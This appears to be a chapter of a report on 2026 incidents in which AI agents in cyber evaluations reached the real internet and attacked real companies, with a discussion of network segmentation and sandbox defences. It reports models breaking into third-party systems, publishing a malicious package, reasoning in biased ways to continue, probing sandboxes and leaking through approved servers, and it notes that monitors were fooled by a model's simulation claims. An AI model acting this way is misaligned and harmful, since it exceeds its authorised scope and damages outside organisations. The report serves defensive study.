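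### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had already led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the machines online without either company knowing.

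In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The agent used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. It had no information that the company existed before it published the package. Publishing also didn't require a maintainer's approval, the requirement that stopped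 the attack on myNetwork.

The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems during another of Irregular's tests. At least some of those tests therefore had an unintended internet connection about six months before Anthropic discovered the problem. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

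Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that configuration failed, no other safeguard kept the agents off the internet.

### Meta and Kimi K3

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a test and attacked an outside organization. In a statement quoted by The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model had also altered the organization's internal systems. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning how the company isolates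 its tests, detects unusual activity and decides when to reduce a model's safeguards.

An incident involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much milder. The model looked up answers on GitHub and didn't attack anyone. Frontier Security, which was testing the model, disclosed the incident; Moonshot did not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier hadn't meant to allow internet access.

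Frontier had used AISI's testing software, and the two disagree about who was responsible for the open connection. Frontier says it used what it understood to be the default configuration, while AISI blames specific choices in the setup. According to Forkast, the software's container sandbox, when enabled, restricts internet access by default, but testers can override this. Frontier concluded that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it" (quoted in Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*).

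### Were these all configuration errors?

Configuration errors explain some of the connections but not all of them:

| Tests by | Was internet access intended? | How the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only for packages | Flaws in the package server | Broke into Hugging Face |
| AISI | Yes | AISI's decision | Targeted real people and an open-source project |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No | A misconfigured environment | Broke into real organizations' systems |
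| Meta, with Irregular | No | The same problem, according to Irregular | Attacked an outside organization |
| Frontier Security | No | A disputed configuration | Looked up answers |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. This fits Anthropic's and Meta's cases, which involved the same outside company, but not AISI's. AISI's setting worked as intended, though AISI may have been wrong to allow open internet access.

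Opening a connection by mistake doesn't explain what the agent did with it. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents had internet access and AISI found no unsanctioned action. In July, Anthropic argued that its own incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models believed the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

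The change followed experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

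In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the behaviours under test about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that simulations may not predict how its models act in the real world. It was also studying its own models, but its conclusion is more credible because it was less flattering to the company than its first explanation. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

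Both the connection and the model's behaviour were necessary for the harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Closing the connection is probably the more dependable fix for now, because a tester can check it before a run but can't yet reliably check how a model will behave. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours when it tested them on the incidents, but monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true.

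Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also make sure the task is solvable, and they should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of assuring the model that it has no access.

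## Network segmentation as containment for AI agents

The harm in Anthropic's tests depended on internet connections that nobody had meant to leave open. *Segmentation* removes such connections in advance by dividing a network or a set of accounts so that control of one part does not give access to the rest. On a reach graph, this means deleting arrows until each starting point leads to only a few dots.

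A missing connection stops misaligned and compromised agents alike, but a company can delete only the arrows it knows about.

### Five layers of separation

A company can draw boundaries at several layers. Something crossed each of them in the incidents of 2026:

| Layer | What it keeps apart | What crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Groups of machines that may not connect to each other | OpenAI's package server, through which agents reached the internet |
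| Accounts and identities | The rights of different people, programs and agents | The token of LiteLLM's agents, which carried the organization owner's rights |
| Clusters | Groups of machines with their own administrators | A credential that Hugging Face had given to several clusters |
| Repositories | Projects with their own access rules and pipelines | One credential that could read all of Grafana Labs' repositories |
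| The agent's machine | The agent's commands and the computer that runs them | A Linux flaw that let OpenAI's agents out of a container |

Credentials made the separation between systems ineffective at LiteLLM, Hugging Face and Grafana Labs. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added a rule to its security controls that each program should have its own credentials, not shared with other programs or between development, testing and production. The shared login on OpenAI's package server and Hugging Face's cluster credential would both have broken that rule.

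At the machine layer, the main choice is between containers and virtual machines. Containers on one computer share its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape to the host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and an agent that compromises that kernel still has to get through the software separating the virtual machine from the host. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for customers, recommends virtual machines for running code that agents write, and separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

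If one layer of containment fails, the others can still restrict an agent. When an OpenAI agent took control of its virtual machine on 9 July, the network controls still blocked its direct connection to the internet, so it had to go through the package server instead.

### Zero trust and microsegmentation

Many older company networks are well defended against outsiders but have few internal barriers. In their study of login records, Dunagan and colleagues found that an intruder could get from almost any office computer to more than 1,000 others. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by NIST in 2020, describes the standard alternative, in which a machine gets no access merely because it is inside the company's network. A central component decides whether to grant each request for a resource, based on who is asking and the state of their device, and a gateway in front of the resource enforces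 the decision.

NIST already warned in that document that an attacker might induce an AI or other software agent to do something the attacker wasn't authorized to do. It also warned that these agents often log in with a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity.

*Microsegmentation* applies the same idea to the network by putting a boundary around a small group of resources, or even a single application. In its July 2025 planning guidance, *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends working in phases: choosing the resources to protect, mapping their dependencies, writing the rules, and then enforcing them. Mapping the dependencies is probably the hardest phase for a company with agents, because an agent may use a connection in ways its designers never considered.

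Governments have since applied the same principles to today's AI agents, which were not the main subject of either document. CISA and the US National Security Agency joined agencies from four other countries in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends handling the risks of agents within an organization's existing arrangements. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organizations to isolate agents, strictly control how systems interact and use overlapping layers of protection.

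### How a zone without internet access can leak

OpenAI's package server shows how a container can reach the internet even when the network enforces all of its rules. Roughly, the rules let containers contact the package server and let the package server contact the internet, but barred containers from contacting the internet. Each rule is sensible, but the first two together create the connection that the third is supposed to rule out, and only the server's software blocks that path. If an agent gets the server to send a request on its behalf, the firewall allows the request because the server is permitted to contact the internet.

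Agents can also exchange information through whatever such a service stores, as they did on OpenAI's message board.

A shared service can restore most of the reach that segmentation removed. Suppose a company divides 100 machines into ten groups of ten, so that an intruder on one machine can reach only the machines in that group. If all 100 install packages from the same server, an intruder who takes over that server can run code on all of them.

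GitLab (2026), which sells a platform for storing and building code, argues that companies usually write their lists of allowed destinations by asking only what data could leave through each one. GitLab says they should also ask what an agent could gain by attacking the destination itself, since a package proxy is a program with logins and possible flaws of its own. It points out that build machines and hosted sandboxes often have the same structure, so the problem extends well beyond companies that test AI models.

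Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead proposed that agents ask an outside person or another agent for a package, and that this party put it somewhere the agents can read but not change. Keirstead also suggested a *data diode*, hardware that passes data in only one direction.

A read-only package store without its own internet connection would have closed the routes that OpenAI's agents used through the proxy. But Keirstead may underestimate the inconvenience. An agent that needs an unusual package would have to stop until someone fetched it, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. Whoever fetches packages also becomes a target for persuasion, and a poisoned package would do as much damage from a read-only store as from anywhere else.

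### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI's August technical report describes a new design for the environment where the agents escaped. OpenAI now plans for the possibility that any single workload, service or machine will be compromised, including through an unknown flaw. Several changes were still in progress when it published the report.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, written before the incident, describes a policy of denying all outbound traffic unless someone had approved the destination. It also describes heavy use of *private links*, which connect a network to an outside provider's service without crossing the public internet. OpenAI used them to keep the list of approved internet destinations short. After the incident, OpenAI named private links among the possible alternative routes out that it was limiting. A private link replaces a connection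 to the internet with one to the provider's service, which may have connections of its own.

The new rules therefore cover *transitive* access as well, meaning access through something else. The table pairs the main changes with the connections they should cut. OpenAI doesn't give a separate cost for each change, so the last column is an estimate of the inconvenience:

| Change | Earlier connection it should cut | Likely cost to researchers |
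|---|---|---|
| Only approved destinations, with fewer routes through shared services and private links | From the package server to any website | Waiting for approval of new destinations |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached service | From a container to Hugging Face and other outside companies | Tasks that can't use live websites |
| Firewalls and gateways that workloads cannot change | From a compromised service to new outbound routes | Slower changes to the network |
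| Virtual machines around high-risk code | From a container to its host and on to the cluster | More computing power and setup |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Between agents through the message board, and from agents to the server's administrator rights | Less convenient access to packages |

OpenAI doesn't say that it has stopped using package servers or deleted every private link. High-risk workloads may still get material from the internet through a cached service, so the new design has a shared component much like the one that failed. In May, agents also misused the permitted web service by using tokens that strangers had left exposed. The cached service will be safer than the old server if agents can't make it fetch an address they choose or leave anything in it for others to find. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads can fetch live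 pages.

### Why the layers have to fail separately

High-risk workloads now sit behind two sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The benefit depends on whether the two can fail together. If each layer fails with probability *p* and a shared weakness takes out both with probability *c*, then the chance that an agent gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²

With *p* at 10% and no shared weakness, an agent gets through both layers 1% of the time. A 2% chance that a shared weakness defeats both layers raises that to about 3%, so most of the risk comes from the shared weakness. Removing it would lower the risk to 1%, while adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the risk to about 2%.

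In the attack of 19 July, the agents found keys for the package server and credentials for the security monitoring sensors in the same store of secrets, so one break-in could have weakened both a barrier and the monitoring meant to protect it. OpenAI now wants independent controls to detect attempts to get around the network rules. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and using its own models to keep testing the boundaries.

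### What the rebuild cost

By the end of August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Some workloads were slowly resuming, while others needed further upgrades. Segmentation accounts for only part of the cost and delays, because OpenAI also used the pause to work on monitoring and on the models' behaviour.

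Similarly, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By then it had made the changes it promised after the incident.

Both organizations had to do much of this work because they were changing systems already in use. A company just starting to use agents should have much less work to do, because it can set up separate accounts and narrow network rules before anyone depends on broader access.

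### AISI's simulated networks, April to December 2026

AISI's tests measure how well agents get through a defended network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Clears All UK Cyberattack Simulators, Doubling Speed Revised*, an AI-written news summary, reports that an early version of the model finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

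AISI then built harder networks with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had gone through a security review. An agent therefore has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about or hadn't thought important.

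AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face in July, failed every time.

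Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- Nobody was defending the network, so the agents could be as noisy as they liked and nobody revoked a credential halfway through.
- AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models.
- A setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The setup error is the biggest problem for judging segmentation, because a boundary's value depends on which side of it the agent starts. With less initial access, the agents might have needed longer or failed more often. The lack of defenders also matters a lot, since revoking credentials did stop the agents at Hugging Face, although it came late.

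Even so, the result is strong evidence about what these models can do. If runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could afford to fail many times. But all the runs used the same network, so they don't show how the models would do on a different one. They also don't show which control was weak.

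Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC has urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice seems right even with the three conditions. An organization assessing its risks in the spring could reasonably have assumed that an agent would get stuck in a well-designed network, but that assumption no longer looks safe.

### A sandbox that leaked through an approved server

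In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. The sandbox lets code contact only approved servers. AIR found that an agent could get one of those servers to pass data to an unapproved server. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its records looked normal.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix. AIR sells AI security, and its demonstration shows only that such a leak is possible. But the leak has a similar structure to the OpenAI package server case, and it appeared in a commercial product that many companies rely on to contain their agents.

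A shorter list of approved servers gives an agent fewer ways to leak data. A company can also keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox, so that a leak reveals little.

### How well can a sandbox hold a hostile coding agent?

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested confinement for coding agents on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so the result applies to misaligned agents too.

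Commey noticed that many published flaws in coding agents share a cause. A check approves only the name of something, such as a file or program, and a later step uses whatever that name leads to, which may be something else. Human approval has the same weakness if the person approves a description and the agent can change what that description refers to.

In Commey's system, the agent can't open files, start programs or use the network itself. It has to ask a separate program, the *broker*, which works out exactly what the request would affect, decides on that, and checks again at the moment of use. Programs that the broker starts run under restrictions derived from the same policy. Commey tried 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents:

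| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list plus a typical sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Commey's broker and sandbox | 2 |

The last figure excludes 14 attacks that the system held for a person to review, so a careless reviewer could have raised it to 16. Commey also designed the defence and the attacks, and fixed eight flaws in the system while building it. An outside attacker would probably find others. The comparison is still striking because the typical sandbox, of a kind companies use today, stopped only 18 of the 74 attacks.

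In both successful attacks, the agent hid a secret in traffic to a destination it was allowed to contact. Checking where data goes cannot fully prevent such a leak, because the destination is legitimate. Commey had excluded this problem from the system's goals, along with flaws in the operating system's sandbox.

The protection also interfered with legitimate work. The system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. A workflow fails if any necessary step fails, so with a 93% chance of success per step, a task of eight independent steps would succeed only about 56% of the time. The system added only a few thousandths of a second per request, so companies may be more tempted to loosen the rules because of blocked work than because of delays.

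### The case for changing agents' behaviour

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the OpenAI incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Cotra expects agents to be much more capable in six months, and if they still have the same motives, they will search for holes in whatever defenders have built by then.

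The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors solved it every time. Boundaries may also have looked stronger than they were because earlier agents didn't test them. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI observed that earlier systems tended to stop when they met a sandbox or another limit, while a newer internal model kept probing.

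The argument is more convincing for guarded connections than for missing ones. The package server had to accept and interpret requests from agents, and a better hacker will find more mistakes in a program like that. An agent can't attack a program it can't contact, however capable it is, so it would need another route, such as a person willing to carry something across. Useful agents need some connections, so a company can't remove them all, but it can choose a few to keep and concentrate on guarding them.

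OpenAI has some evidence that instructions and tooling can greatly change a model's behaviour. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. The rate with a public product's instructions and tooling was less than a hundredth of the rate with the sparse instructions used in research. OpenAI identifies the product as the coding product Codex in the technical report and as ChatGPT in the accompanying post, but describes a drop of about the same size in both.

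This was a preliminary result from one test, and OpenAI was studying its own models. It also concerns agents that go astray on their own. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read is working against its instructions, and general advice to be careful had little effect in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Still, changes to instructions and tooling alone produced a hundredfold drop, which suggests that OpenAI could have avoided much of the trouble without any new security technology. Telling an agent to stay within its task shouldn't make it much worse at the hacking the test is supposed to measure.

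### Why a lower rate leaves the worst case unchanged

A hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour does nothing to limit the damage in the cases that remain. Take the invented company with 12 repositories, and suppose it runs 10,000 agent tasks a year, of which 1% go wrong. Each agent's token opens all 12 repositories. The company can reduce the rate a hundredfold, narrow each token to one repository, or do both:

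| | Cases a year | Repositories exposed per case | Total exposures a year | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Better behaviour | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Narrower tokens | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Better agent behaviour reduces the average damage more here, but narrower tokens do more to limit the worst case. With one case expected per year, the company still has about a 63% chance of at least one that year, and a single case could reach all 12 repositories. If losing them all at once would ruin the company, the worst case matters more than the average.

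The example assumes that an agent's reach stays the same while it misbehaves, which was not true at OpenAI. Agents there found new routes and shared them on a message board, so one agent's discovery increased what hundreds of others could do. Good behaviour can therefore also protect the boundary, because an agent that never looks for holes won't find any. Limiting shared access can likewise reduce the effects of bad behaviour, since a single badly behaved agent would have had far fewer routes available without the message board.

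Newer models still need boundaries. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security limits and staying within its authorized scope. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra exceeded its scope in independent tests, including by attempting supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers. The Australian Signals Directorate's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns.

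Developers are also trying to change the motives that Cotra worries about. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely, and is teaching its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Cotra wants minimum standards enforced equally on all developers, so that none loses out by taking the time to do this.

Most companies that use agents can't take part in that work, because they don't train the models or see how others trained them. They can write clearer instructions and choose a better-behaved product, but they have much more control over their own tokens, networks and pipelines. They can limit what an agent can reach through them without waiting for a better model.
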